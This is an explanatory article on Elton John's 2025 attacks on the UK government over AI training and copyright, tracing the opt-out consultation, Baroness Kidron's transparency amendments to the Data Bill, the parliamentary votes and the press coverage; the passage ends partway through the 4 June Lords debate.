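# Elton John's 2025 attacks on the UK government over AI and copyright

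## The consultation, the Data Bill and the artists' campaign before 18 May 2025

In a BBC interview on 18 May 2025, the singer and songwriter Elton John attacked the British government over its plans for artificial intelligence (AI) and copyright, calling ministers "absolute losers" and the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, "a bit of a moron". The dispute was over whether AI companies may train their models on songs, books and pictures without asking the owners, and whether they must disclose which works they have used. The government had put both questions to the public in a consultation that closed in February 2025. Parliament was separately fighting over disclosure in the Data (Use and Access) Bill (the Data Bill), and some press reports conflated the bill with the consultation.

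### Why training involves copying

Generative AI models learn to produce text, images or music from very large numbers of existing examples. A developer first collects the examples, often with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and downloads what it finds. The developer then stores the files and runs training software that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output follows the patterns in the material. Even if the finished model contains no recognisable recording of a song used in training, the developer has copied that song at least once, and copying is one of the acts that copyright reserves to the owner. *Copyright and AI* (2024), the government consultation paper from the Intellectual Property Office, states that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless a legal exception applies.

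In 2025, UK law had a narrow copyright exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of protected works. According to *TDM and training AI models*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has allowed copying for such analysis since 2014, but only if the purpose is non-commercial and the user already has lawful access to the work. The exception could cover a university researcher studying song lyrics but not a company training a music generator to sell subscriptions.

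Ministers nevertheless described the law as disputed. *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, the written evidence to MPs from Baroness Kidron, the peer who led the opposition to them on this subject, called the law "completely clear" that unlicensed commercial use was theft. The government's own statement of the rule largely supports her on commercial training inside the UK, although some developers argued that existing exceptions covered them. Training abroad was a harder case because copyright law applies where the copying takes place. The consultation paper acknowledged that the leading developers trained their models in other countries, outside the reach of UK law. Rights holders disagreed. The picture agency Getty Images was arguing in the High Court that Stability AI had infringed its rights by bringing a model into the UK, wherever it had been trained.

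### The consultation's four options

The Labour government, elected in July 2024, opened the consultation on 17 December 2024 and closed it on 25 February 2025, according to the dates on the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page. Some reference pages wrongly attribute it to the Conservatives, possibly because of an earlier plan. The previous Conservative government consulted in 2021 and initially decided on a copyright exception for any commercial purpose, with no way for owners to object, but the exception never became law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024).

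Labour's paper set out four options, numbered from 0 to 3.

| Option | Rule for AI training | The government's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Existing law continues | Owners still struggle to enforce their rights, and AI developers, small ones in particular, still face legal risk |
| 1. Licensing in all cases | Developers need an express licence, even if they train abroad and offer the model in the UK | More control for owners, but less AI investment, and some of the most capable models might not reach the UK |
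| 2. Exception without opt-out | Developers may use any work, for commercial purposes too, with few or no restrictions | Good for AI investment, but owners lose control and payment, and the rule might conflict with international law |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Developers may use any work to which they have lawful access, unless the owner has reserved the rights | Preferred, on condition that transparency measures come with it |

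The case for the fourth of these, the opt-out, was mainly economic. The government wanted AI companies to train in Britain and believed that legal uncertainty was driving them elsewhere, losing the country investment and leaving British artists with no claim under UK law against the companies that mattered most. Ministers reasoned that a clear right to train on anything not expressly reserved would bring developers into the UK and under its copyright law, while owners who opted out could sell licences. The Intellectual Property Office cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could in time raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. Ministers had also commissioned Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. But they had promised to support the creative industries too, which were worth £124.8 billion a year to the economy.

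Much depended on whether artists could opt out in practice. The most widely adopted tool was robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the crawlers that should stay away. It works for whole sites and cannot protect an individual song. That suits a newspaper, which controls its own site, far better than a musician, whose recordings are on streaming services, video platforms and fans' pages. The Intellectual Property Office recognised that a reservation attached to one copy of a work would leave other copies unmarked, and asked respondents what a developer should do in that case. It also acknowledged that the European Union's similar rule had produced inconsistent practice, and that nobody could yet tell how far it had increased licensing. The government promised not to introduce the exception until workable tools and transparency rules were in place.

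Kidron also doubted the economic argument. She wrote that cheaper energy and weaker data protection law would keep developers abroad whatever Britain did about copyright, so the opt-out would only let them take British work for free and train elsewhere. Neither side had good figures on the economic effects. The UK government's *Summary assessment of options* graded likely effects as positive, negative, neutral or uncertain, and in May 2025 ministers were still promising a full economic impact assessment.

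### What the Data Bill contained

The Data Bill covered subjects including digital identity checks and a national register of underground pipes and cables. When ministers introduced it, it had no provisions on AI and copyright. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of a debate on 12 May 2025, the government's minister in the House of Lords told peers that the Bill contained no opt-out and no power to create one later. The trade magazine Broadcast had confused the Bill with the consultation, reporting that the Bill "previously put the onus on creators" to opt out.

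Kidron brought copyright into the Data Bill. A former film director, she sits in the Lords as a crossbencher, a member without a party. Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2024) records her interests as chair of the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, and as an adviser to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She accepted the existing copyright rules but told the Lords that owners could not enforce them because AI companies kept their training material secret, saying "what you cannot see you cannot enforce".

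Peers first backed her on 28 January 2025, by 145 votes to 126 according to the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) voting record. That first package was broad. It would have:

- applied UK copyright law to crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the UK, wherever the training took place;
- made operators identify their crawlers and use separate ones for separate purposes, so that a website could appear in search results without also feeding an AI model;
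- made companies disclose the works they had scraped, in enough detail for an owner to find a single title;
- given the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, power to fine companies that failed to comply, and let copyright owners take them to court.

The government used its majority in the House of Commons to replace these clauses with a duty to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within 12 months. Kidron called the replacements "toothless" and returned on 12 May with a shorter text, Amendment 49B.

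This May version of the transparency amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments*, required ministers to lay draft regulations before Parliament within 12 months. The regulations would cover any business that offered an AI model to a significant number of UK users or aimed it at the UK market. These businesses would have to publish information about the material they used at every stage, from initial training and later adjustment to retrieval, in which a finished model looks up documents while composing an answer. They would also have to name their crawlers, the company responsible for each and its purpose. Most importantly for artists, they would have to provide "an effective mechanism" for copyright owners to identify each of their works in the material. Ministers could set lighter rules for small companies.

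Kidron said that the new text was slimmer but "covers the same ground". It covered most of it, but omitted the requirement for separate crawlers and the named regulator, although BCLP's *AI and Copyright* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that the May text gave powers to the Information Commissioner. It also omitted a more important clause, which applied UK copyright law to models trained abroad.

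Disclosure would have helped a songwriter who suspected that a company had trained a music generator on her albums. She could have searched the company's records for her titles instead of relying on songs that sounded like hers, since a similar style does not prove copying. If she found her titles and had granted no licence, she could have asked for payment, with a possible lawsuit as leverage, or sued with evidence of the copying. She would also have known whether a company was using her work while negotiating with her. Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Commons culture committee, told MPs that some developers were "feigning licensing negotiations" with owners whose work they were scraping. But if the copying had taken place in California, the May amendment would have given the songwriter this information without settling whether she had a claim in a British court.

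The technology companies' trade association, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, objected to disclosure on other grounds, warning that it could expose trade secrets and endanger the security of models. Kidron replied that a company's valuable secrets lay in how it selected and weighted its data, and that each owner would learn only about their own works. She added that a company with licences would find disclosure easy, since it would already have the paperwork. That is true of licensed material, but less obviously true of the billions of items that crawlers have gathered from the open web, where a developer may not know who owns what.

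### John and the letter to the Prime Minister

John had endorsed Labour in the last days of the campaign before the July 2024 election. Early in 2025 he joined Paul McCartney in opposing the government's copyright plans, objecting at that stage to the opt-out. He told *The Sunday Times* that the plans would give large technology companies free access to artists' work, which they would use to make competing music.

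By May the campaign had moved on to disclosure. Over the weekend before the Lords vote of 12 May, more than 400 signatories, including John, McCartney and Dua Lipa, published an open letter urging the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, to accept Kidron's proposals. Oyama (2025), writing for the film and television producers' association Pact in *Baroness Kidron's AI Bill Amendments Pass in Lords*, counted creative businesses, including Pact, among the signatories, though news reports tended to describe them as 400 artists. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of creative organisations, was behind the campaign.

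### Ping-pong and the two votes

A bill normally becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same wording. If they still disagree at the end, the bill passes back and forth between them in a stage called ping-pong, with each House accepting, rejecting or rewriting the other's changes. The Lords can use this stage to delay a bill and extract concessions, but the unelected Lords usually give way in the end. Labour's large majority also meant that Kidron could not expect to win in the Commons without the government's consent.

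On 12 May peers passed Kidron's Amendment 49B by 272 votes to 125, according to the UK Parliament record. Her majority had grown from 19 in January to 147. A change in the Conservative position may explain the increase better than the letter, which had appeared only about two days earlier. Only 22 Conservatives had voted with Kidron in January, when their front bench disliked the drafting. In May the front bench said it was "delighted" to support her, citing the new provisions for small businesses.

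Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, put the government's case to MPs on 14 May. In Hansard's *Consideration of Lords message* (2025), he argued that disclosure was one of several connected problems, including technical standards, enforcement, rights over a person's likeness and the copyright status of works made by AI, and that Parliament should settle them "in the round rather than piecemeal". Ministers had 11,500 consultation responses to read first. Existing copyright law would meanwhile stay unchanged, and publishers and music labels were already signing licences under it. He also objected that the amendment would do nothing for artists "today", because its regulations were months away.

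The argument against piecemeal legislation had some merit. Disclosure rules are of limited use until Parliament decides who enforces them and what happens to models trained overseas, and the May text left much of that to later regulations or the courts. Bryant's complaint about delay was weaker, because Kidron's deadline for draft regulations was 12 months and the government had allowed itself the same time just to produce its report.

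MPs also pressed Bryant on the opt-out. The Labour MP Anneliese Midgley cited an *Observer* story in which a source close to Kyle said the opt-out was no longer his preferred option, and asked Bryant to confirm it. Bryant said only that the government was "open-minded". Two days earlier, his colleague in the Lords had promised proposals based on evidence "rather than any preferred option". Ministers were already moving away from the opt-out before John gave his interview, though none would say in Parliament that they had dropped it.

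The Commons then rejected Amendment 49B by 297 votes to 168 (Beyond the Vote, *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM*, 2025). The formal reason MPs gave the Lords was that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds", a subject on which the Commons claims the final say. By convention, peers do not insist on an amendment after such a reply, so Kidron had to draft another version.

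## The BBC interview of 18 May 2025 and how it was reported

John recorded his interview on Saturday 17 May, three days after MPs rejected Amendment 49B. The date comes from the BBC photograph published with The Independent's *Sir Elton John 'incredibly betrayed' by Government's path on copyright law* (2025), a report by the news agency PA. BBC One broadcast the interview the next morning on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, a weekly politics programme. The episode guide in Sky's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* lists a Labour minister, a Conservative frontbencher and a businessman among the other guests, and the episode's title mentions the coming UK-EU summit before John. The playwright James Graham sat beside John during the interview.

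### What John said

John called the government "absolute losers" and said he was "very angry" and "incredibly betrayed". He called Kyle "a bit of a moron" and said Starmer needed to "wise up". Channels TV's *Elton John Blasts UK Government Over 'Criminal' Copyright Plans* also quoted him as saying that ministers "have no right to sell us down the river". He had campaigned for them less than a year earlier, which helps explain the word "betrayed".

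Graham was milder. He said ministers understood the value of creativity, but he was frustrated by their complacency or their willingness to "let Silicon Valley tech bros get it all their own way", according to GB News' *Sir Elton John, 78, fumes Starmer needs to 'wise up'*.

John's case against the policy was mostly about people with less money than he has. He said young artists "haven't got the resources to keep checking or fight big tech" (Holton, 2025, *'Criminal': Elton John condemns UK's AI copyright plans*, Reuters). He thought the policy would "rob young people" of income and legacy. He imagined ministers dismissing the dispute because old people like him could afford it.

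This was a fair criticism of the opt-out. Under that plan, a new songwriter would have had to reserve her rights, find out whether developers were respecting the reservation, and sue if they were not. A star has a publisher and lawyers to do this. But existing law also leaves the songwriter to find the copying and bring the claim herself. England has a small claims track for copyright disputes worth up to £10,000, which keeps legal costs down, though she must still prove that the company copied her song. Kidron's amendment would have made it cheaper to check for copying, but would not have covered the cost of a claim.

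John also argued that creative work comes from people. He said a machine has no soul, heart or passion, whereas human beings create "to bring pleasure to lots of people". He was not against AI in general but wanted to draw a line at music and creativity. His claim about souls cannot be verified, and it does not settle who should pay for training data. It is more relevant to another question in the consultation, whether to keep a British rule that gives copyright to computer-generated works that have no human author.

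John correctly said the Lords vote had been "more than two to one in our favour". Peers voted 272 to 125, or about 2.2 to one, but they were voting on disclosure, not the opt-out. Two days later the elected Commons voted the other way by nearly 1.8 to one. Bryant had given MPs good and bad reasons for waiting, but ministers had not dismissed the Lords vote on the ground that rich musicians could cope.

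### "Theft" and "a criminal offence"

John said that the government would be "committing theft, thievery on a high scale". Reporters differed on whether he meant that it was already doing so. Holton wrote that he had accused ministers of theft "by proposing" the change, while Channels TV reported him as saying that it would be theft if the plans went ahead. Music Week's *Elton John calls government 'absolute losers' over AI proposals* also presented the remark as a warning about the future, which is probably the better reading. Reports also differed on his use of the word "criminal". The Independent quoted him as saying "It's criminal, in that I feel incredibly betrayed", which sounds like a figure of speech. Holton's version has "and" instead of "in that", which turns the remark into an accusation. John was more explicit elsewhere in the interview, saying of the threat to young people's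 income, "it's a criminal offence, I think".

This was wrong as a statement of law. Copyright infringement in the UK is usually a civil matter, in which the owner sues and a court can award damages or order the copying to stop. The owner does not have to prove dishonesty.

Only some copyright infringement is a crime. Section 107 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers people who make infringing copies for sale or hire, deal in them commercially, or hold them in the course of a business in order to infringe further. A related offence covers putting works online without permission. For each offence, the prosecution must show that the defendant knew, or had reason to believe, that the conduct was infringing. The most serious offences carry up to ten years in prison. The usual defendants are sellers of counterfeit discs and operators of illegal streaming services. The law might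 conceivably cover an AI company that knowingly kept pirated recordings for training, but it would be hard to convict a developer that honestly believed an exception covered its copying.

Theft is a separate offence under the Theft Act 1968, which applies in England and Wales. It means dishonestly taking another person's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. Someone who copies a song leaves the owner with the song and the copyright, so even piracy is not normally theft legally, although Kidron and the music industry used the word as freely as John did.

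Ministers would commit neither a civil wrong nor a crime by changing the law, whatever the companies' legal position. If Parliament creates an exception, copying that it covers is no longer infringement. Parliament has already created exceptions for quotation, parody and news reporting, among other uses, often without any payment to the owner. John's point still holds as a moral one, that a company should not profit from a musician's work without paying for it. The more than 1,000 musicians who released a silent album in February 2025 had put the complaint more exactly when they said, according to Channels TV, that the changes would legalise music theft.

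Even as a moral description, "without paying" needs a qualification, because the opt-out would have let companies take for free only the works that nobody had reserved. How much this matters depends on how many artists could have made the opt-out work, which is also the issue in John's argument about young musicians.

### The threat to take ministers to court

John said he was ready to take ministers to court if the government did not change course: "We'll fight it all the way." He did not say what legal claim he would bring. Neither of the two plausible routes could have led a court to strike down an Act of Parliament.

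John could have asked the High Court to review the consultation. English courts require a public body that consults to do so while its plans are still at a formative stage, to give people enough information and time to respond properly, and to consider the answers conscientiously. Ministers may name a preferred option if they keep an open mind. John's lawyers might have argued that ministers had already made up their minds, or that nobody could respond properly without a full economic impact assessment. The first argument would have been difficult to make while ministers were still reading the responses and calling themselves open-minded. Timing was also a problem. Claimants must normally act promptly, and within three months of the decision they object to. In May 2025 the consultation was five months old and the government had not yet taken a final decision. If John had won, ministers would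 probably have had to consult again, but they could then have adopted the same policy.

The other route was the Human Rights Act 1998, which gives effect in UK law to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions, and the European Court of Human Rights treats copyright as a possession. But a state may limit property rights in the public interest if it strikes a fair balance between the public and the owner, and courts give governments considerable latitude on economic policy. Ministers would have argued that the opt-out kept the balance fair. John's best reply would have been that the opt-out did little to protect young artists because they could not use it in practice. His case would have been stronger if the new law had also excused copying done before it came into force.

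Even if John had won in court, the judges could not have struck down an Act of Parliament. British courts accept that Parliament can make or repeal any law, and the Human Rights Act preserves that principle. Judges must read legislation compatibly with Convention rights where possible. If it is not possible, the higher courts may declare the legislation incompatible, but it stays in force until ministers or Parliament change it. Governments usually respond to such declarations, though the law does not require them to.

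Regulations are more vulnerable to legal challenge than Acts, because ministers make them under powers that Parliament has limited. In 2014 the government made regulations allowing people to copy, for private use, music they had bought. The Musicians' Union, UK Music and a songwriters' association challenged them, and in 2015 the High Court quashed them because ministers lacked the evidence to conclude that the harm to rights holders would be minimal. That case rested partly on European Union law, which no longer binds the UK in the same way, but it still suggests that John's threat would have been more credible against an exception made by regulations than against one in an Act.

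John does not appear to have brought a case. The opt-out never became law, so he had no exception to challenge. He invoked rights again in September 2025, as one of more than 70 artists who signed a letter accusing Labour of failing to defend their basic human rights by blocking disclosure, as Hot Press' *Elton John, Kate Bush and more top UK artists sign letter* (2025) reported.

### The government's reply and UK Music's statement

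A government spokesperson replied the same day that the government would consider no changes to copyright law "unless we are completely satisfied they work for creators", according to the BBC's *Sir Elton John 'very angry' over AI plans*. GB News reported a longer version of the reply, which said that ministers wanted both the creative industries and AI companies to "flourish", thought it "vital" to work through the consultation responses, and would publish a report and an economic impact assessment.

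The Independent printed a longer statement from Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It estimated that the Data Bill would be worth £10 billion to the economy over ten years. It also said that the government was "separately consulting" on AI and copyright and would not legislate until it had a practical plan. The £10 billion estimate covered the whole Bill, so it does not show what the opt-out or the transparency amendment would have been worth.

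Little of this was new. Ministers had already offered the report and the assessment in the Commons. They promised to satisfy themselves that a change worked for creators, which left them to judge whether they had kept that promise. The spokesperson did not withdraw the opt-out or explain how a young musician would use it.

Tom Kiehl, chief executive of the trade body UK Music, supported John, telling the BBC that ministers seemed ready to make the music industry "a sacrificial lamb" to please American technology companies. He said that ministers had themselves chosen music as one of the sectors to drive growth, so it would be a "catastrophic mistake" to let AI firms use its work without payment or permission. He also accused Starmer of putting the dreams of the next generation of musicians at risk. Kiehl's economic argument was a useful addition to John's because it appealed to the government's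 own aims. Like John, he did not mention the right to opt out.

He had probably not written the statement for the occasion. UK Music's *The Prime Minister holds the dreams of our industry in his hands* has the same wording alongside quotations from Paul McCartney's interview with Kuenssberg earlier in the year. A close variant appears in UK Music's *Big tech firms must not trump UK's £126 billion creative sector*, issued around the time of Kyle's visit to a conference in California in March.

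### How the press reported it

Several outlets put John's insults in their headlines. Zemler's *Elton John calls UK government 'absolute losers' over AI copyright plans*, in Rolling Stone, gave the remark about Kyle near the top and the argument about young artists further down. The business newspaper City AM ran the PA report as Besley's *Elton John slams government as 'losers' over AI copyright row*, while The Independent ran much the same text with "incredibly betrayed" in the headline. Other headlines used "criminal" or, in Digital Watch's *Elton John threatens legal fight over AI use*, the threat to sue. The remark about Kyle was reported less widely than its later fame might suggest, and neither Holton nor The Independent included it.

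Labour's critics on both sides used the interview. The Spectator Australia's *Elton John* (2025), an item from the conservative magazine's gossip column, began with Labour's loss of its core vote and recalled John's appearance at a celebrity rally in the last week of the 2024 campaign. Its headline quoted him as calling Labour "absolute losers", although he had used the phrase about "the government". The column also described the policy as a plan "to regulate AI", though the plan was nearly the opposite, to relax copyright for AI companies. GB News, a right-leaning broadcaster, called the interview a "furious rant" and led with his rebuke to Starmer.

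On the left, The Canary's *Elton John attacks Labour's 'government of losers' in furious tirade* (2025) presented the policy as one more betrayal of workers. It compared wanting both industries to flourish with wanting the same for banks and bank robbers. The Canary nonetheless objected to "moron" as an ableist slur and printed it with an asterisk. The socialist daily Morning Star's *Elton John 'incredibly betrayed' by government's path on copyright law* was the PA report with small changes and no commentary of its own.

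Many readers would have come away with a wrong idea of what Parliament was voting on, partly because some reports put the copyright exception inside the Data Bill. Fortune's *British government under fire from hundreds of artists* (2025), written by the French news agency AFP and published five days before the broadcast, said that Labour wanted to introduce the exception "with its Data (Use and Access) Bill". The Canary reproduced a social media post from the news site PoliticsJOE that made the same claim about "the bill", then correctly described the amendment a few paragraphs later. Holton avoided the mistake by describing the opt-out proposal without mentioning the Bill. The Independent's readers could have found the correction at the bottom of the page, where the department said it was consulting separately.

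Some reports also misdescribed the amendment. The Independent reported that peers wanted to ensure that copyright holders "would have to give permission over whether their work was used", and could then see what companies had taken. Fortune said much the same, and Music Week described permission as the amendment's aim. But Amendment 49B required only disclosure. Its text, in the UK Parliament paper recording its rejection, does not contain the words "permission", "consent" or "licence". Kidron's replacement, which UK Parliament published on 15 May, also covered only information about which works a company had used and how it had obtained them.

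The BBC, GB News and Digital Watch correctly described the amendment as a disclosure rule. At least one opponent also understood it that way. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained in Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models* that developers would have to "disclose all individual works" they used.

News agencies spread the permission error widely. The Independent, City AM and the Morning Star all carried PA's sentence, and Channels TV, a Nigerian broadcaster, published almost the same words in a text that Newstalk ZB's *'Absolute losers': Elton John's fiery critique of UK copyright reforms* (2025) credited to AFP. The four reports are therefore not four independent confirmations of the claim. The mistake is understandable, because Kidron wanted disclosure so that owners could enforce their existing right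 to refuse. But it was unfair to the MPs who rejected her text, since it made them appear to have voted against requiring artists' permission. Commercial training in the UK needed a licence both before and after the vote.

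## How ministers and Parliament responded, 19 May to 19 June 2025

On Monday 19 May 2025, the day after John's interview, the Data Bill returned to the House of Lords, where Kidron proposed a new version of her transparency amendment. Over the next three weeks, peers backed her three more times and MPs overruled them each time, until the Lords settled for a set of government reports.

The table gives the winning side first. The Lords figures come from UK Parliament voting records. The Commons figures come from websites that republish parliamentary data: Beyond the Vote (2025) for 22 May, Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) for 3 June, and TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) for 10 June. One press count gave the government 304 votes on 10 June instead of 303.

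| Date | House | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Lords | 289–118 | Peers pass Amendment 49D, requiring regulations on disclosure |
| 22 May | Commons | 195–124 | MPs reject 49D |
| 2 June | Lords | 242–116 | Peers pass Amendment 49F, requiring a draft Bill on disclosure |
| 3 June | Commons | 317–185 | MPs reject 49F |
| 4 June | Lords | 221–116 | Peers insist on 49F |
| 10 June | Commons | 303–189 | MPs reject 49F again and offer reporting duties instead |

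### 19 May: the Lords discuss John

Kidron had rewritten her amendment to answer the previous week's objections. Amendment 49B had given ministers 12 months to produce draft regulations. Under 49D they could wait until six months after they published their promised report on copyright and AI, which could mean 18 months after the Bill became law. The regulations also now "may" provide for enforcement, so ministers could choose to spend nothing on it. Complete Music Update's *Government should have "leapt at opportunity" to save creative industries says Kidron* (2025) explained that tying the deadline to the report was mainly an attempt to avoid the objection about public money.

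The duty on AI companies was also looser. They would have had to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" about which works they had used and how they had obtained them, but they would no longer have had a separate duty to name their crawlers. Kidron told peers that if ministers would not accept a deadline tied to their own report, the report might be only a "political gesture". Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister in charge of the Bill in the Lords, repeated Bryant's argument against piecemeal legislation.

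John came up several times. Lord Dobbs, the Conservative peer who wrote the novel *House of Cards*, called him a national treasure and said Labour should listen to him because he had supported the party at the last election. According to Hansard, Dobbs quoted John as calling the government "total losers", though John had said "absolute losers". Dobbs argued that the real losers would be the nearly 2.5 million people in the creative industries, and added that it would be "entirely inappropriate" to apply the phrase to the minister in front of him.

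Lord Watson of Wyre Forest was on John's side but more critical of him. Watson, a Labour peer, chairs the trade body UK Music, whose chief executive had supported John the day before. In a speech full of Elton John song titles, he said that John had been "wrong yesterday to personalise this debate" but had earned a hearing as one of the country's greatest songwriters. Watson then voted against his own party, arguing that ministers had offered no credible alternative.

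Lord Knight of Weymouth, another Labour peer, agreed about the personal remarks and explained how the government had got into trouble. According to Hansard, he did not think that the Bill did "active harm to the creative sector", but he said the consultation had "preferred the wrong option" and the industry no longer believed ministers' reassurances. Knight said he would vote with Kidron so that Kyle would have a few days to reflect before having to return to the Commons and speak for himself.

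Kidron's majority rose from 147 to 171, and 18 Labour peers voted with her. John's interview may have persuaded a few of them, but Conservatives cast 123 of her 289 votes, and their front bench had switched to supporting her a week before he spoke.

### 22 May: Kyle's speech

Bryant had put the government's case to MPs in the previous round. Kyle did it himself on 22 May, four days after John called him a moron on television. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) records that he began by thanking the creative industries, counted Ian McKellen, Kate Bush "and, yes, Sir Elton John" among the country's national treasures, and said he had seen all three perform live.

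He then said he regretted that the consultation had collided with the Bill and that, by indicating a preferred option, he had "appeared to some" to have taken a side. The Labour MP Alison Hume asked him to confirm "once and for all" that he had abandoned the opt-out. Kyle replied that he had once believed opting out could bring the two sides together, "but I now accept that that is not the case". This went further than anything Bryant had said in the Commons on 14 May, but it did not rule out adopting the opt-out without the support of both sides.

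Kyle gave several reasons for rejecting the amendment all the same:

- The Bill was about data and had never been meant to deal with AI and copyright.
- Disclosure was only one part of the problem, as Bryant had already argued.
- The amendment left too much to whoever was Secretary of State, and his successors might use the powers in "vastly different ways".
- Companies had already copied much of the material in other countries, where British law did not reach.

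He also said that the amendment "does not include powers of enforcement". That was wrong, because 49D expressly allowed the regulations to provide for enforcement, though he was right that it did not say how. Kidron had loosened the wording because MPs had rejected her previous text on grounds of cost, so he was criticising her for leaving out the detail that had led to that rejection. The overseas argument applied better to her January package than to this amendment, which would only have required companies offering their models in Britain to disclose what they had used. However, a company with no British office might have been hard to punish for refusing.

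Kyle's main new offer was a series of expert working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards, with members from the technology and creative sectors. He promised to share their results with both Houses. He also asked for a calmer debate, saying it had never needed "the language of conflict, betrayal or slavery". John had said he felt "incredibly betrayed", but so had many others, and Kyle did not name anyone.

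When the Conservative MP Joe Robertson challenged him, Kyle wrongly said that the Bill "does not mention AI or copyright—it has nothing to do with those items". On 7 May, Bryant had amended the Bill's long title, the formal statement of its purposes, on the government's behalf. The amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), added copyright works and "the development of artificial intelligence systems". The government's other amendments that day, listed in Parallel Parliament (2025), included a clause requiring ministers to assess the economic impact of each of the consultation's four options. Kyle could accurately have said that the Bill did not change copyright law, as Jones told the Lords on 2 June.

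### The MPs' replies

Pete Wishart, the Scottish National Party MP for Perth and Kinross-shire, raised John's threat to sue. He told the House to look at John's reaction on the Sunday, "not just the choice of language" about ministers but that he felt "so dismissed he is even threatening legal action". Wishart saw this as a sign of growing public anger. He did not object to working groups or a later Bill, but he called Kyle's speech a "Just trust me" homily and wanted immediate action.

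Labour MPs mostly praised Kyle's tone and then pressed him on his policy. Polly Billington asked twice why he would not take a backstop power, which ministers could leave unused unless AI companies kept breaking the rules. Emily Darlington asked what would happen if voluntary disclosure failed. Kyle answered that he would bring in comprehensive legislation as soon as he could, but gave no date.

MPs and ministers also argued about whether the law was clear. Dinenage accused ministers of repeating a mantra about uncertainty. Kyle denied using the word and said that existing copyright law was "very certain, but it is not fit for purpose". The Conservative John Whittingdale pointed out that the ministers' foreword to the consultation paper had suggested otherwise. On 3 June Bryant also told MPs that copyright law was clear, but on 4 June Jones told peers that the law in this area was "complex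 and disputed".

Kyle spoke for 33 minutes of a debate limited to an hour, and a Conservative complained about this, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). Whittingdale was surprised that no Labour backbencher would speak for the government's position. The Conservative front bench thanked Kyle for admitting mistakes but said that "reviews" had merely become "working groups". Sir Julian Lewis, also a Conservative, asked whether Kyle might thank the Lords, since he might not have felt the need to say any of this without their persistence.

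The government won by 71 votes. Its formal reason to the Lords was again the cost to public funds, according to UK Parliament. Kyle insisted, correctly, that this was the Chair's ruling and not ministers'. But the Deputy Speaker had also said she would record a waiver if MPs agreed to the amendment, so the rule did not prevent them from accepting it.

### 2 and 3 June: concessions and a draft Bill

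On 2 June, Jones offered the Lords three concessions, according to UK Parliament. Ministers would publish the economic assessment and the copyright report within nine months of the Bill becoming law, instead of 12. If they had not finished after six months, Kyle would update Parliament on their progress. The report would also cover how to treat models trained overseas and who should enforce the rules, two subjects from Kidron's earlier amendments.

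Kidron was not satisfied. She reminded Jones that in January 2024, while in opposition, Jones had hoped another Bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek". She also said delay mattered so much because many of the people she spoke for are freelancers who have no sick pay, holiday pay or employer's pension and must cover all of these from their royalties.

Her new text, Amendment 49F, no longer required regulations. Within three months of the copyright report, Kyle would have to give the Commons his view of how much infringement AI companies were committing and what it cost British businesses. On the same day, he would have to publish a draft Bill making the companies disclose which works they had used, how they had got them and which third parties had supplied them. The draft would have to provide for enforcement, and committees of both Houses would examine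 it. Peers passed the amendment by 242 votes to 116.

The next day Bryant told MPs that the first half of the amendment was unnecessary because the government's report would cover it. He called the second half constitutionally unsound. He argued that one session of Parliament could not bind another, and said he could not think of any Bill in history that had required a future Bill and specified its contents. Westminster Brief has the full exchange.

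Parliament had recently placed a similar duty on ministers. Section 16 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 required them to publish a draft Bill on environmental principles within six months, and listed what it had to contain, including a public body that could take enforcement action. Amendment 49F also would not have bound a later Parliament, which could have rejected the draft or repealed the duty. Bryant argued more convincingly that the process would be slow. A draft Bill might appear a year after the Data Bill became law, then go to committees before a real Bill was introduced. Each of Kidron's rewrites had lengthened the process, largely because she was trying to meet the government's objections.

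Billington suggested that it would be quicker to take a reserve power over AI, as a Labour government had done in its 2010 Digital Economy Bill, which included a power to use against illegal music downloading if the problem grew. Bryant replied that MPs can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and that a disclosure duty would probably need a new offence to back it up. This was a reasonable objection to making the whole policy by regulation, but a less convincing reason to have no power in reserve while ministers worked out the policy.

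MPs doubted the working groups as well. One reminded Bryant that the previous government had tried the same thing, but the talks had collapsed because AI companies would not engage. "We will make sure that they engage," Bryant replied. He thought the groups might agree some voluntary arrangements in the meantime, and he promised that both sides would meet together, with British technology companies included as well as the large American ones.

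### 4 June: the fear of losing the Bill

The Commons could not object to Amendment 49F on grounds of cost, so it told the Lords that the proposed statement was "unnecessary", according to UK Parliament. The convention that had kept peers from insisting on Kidron's earlier versions therefore did not apply, and on 4 June she asked them to insist on this one.

If one House insists on an amendment and the other insists on rejecting it, with neither offering an alternative, the Bill falls. The Parliament Acts let the Commons pass some Bills without the Lords' consent, but they do not apply to Bills that begin in the Lords, as this one had. Jones warned peers that they were approaching a "precipice" and might lose new offences on sexual deepfakes, measures to help bereaved parents preserve their children's data, and the Bill's promised economic benefits.

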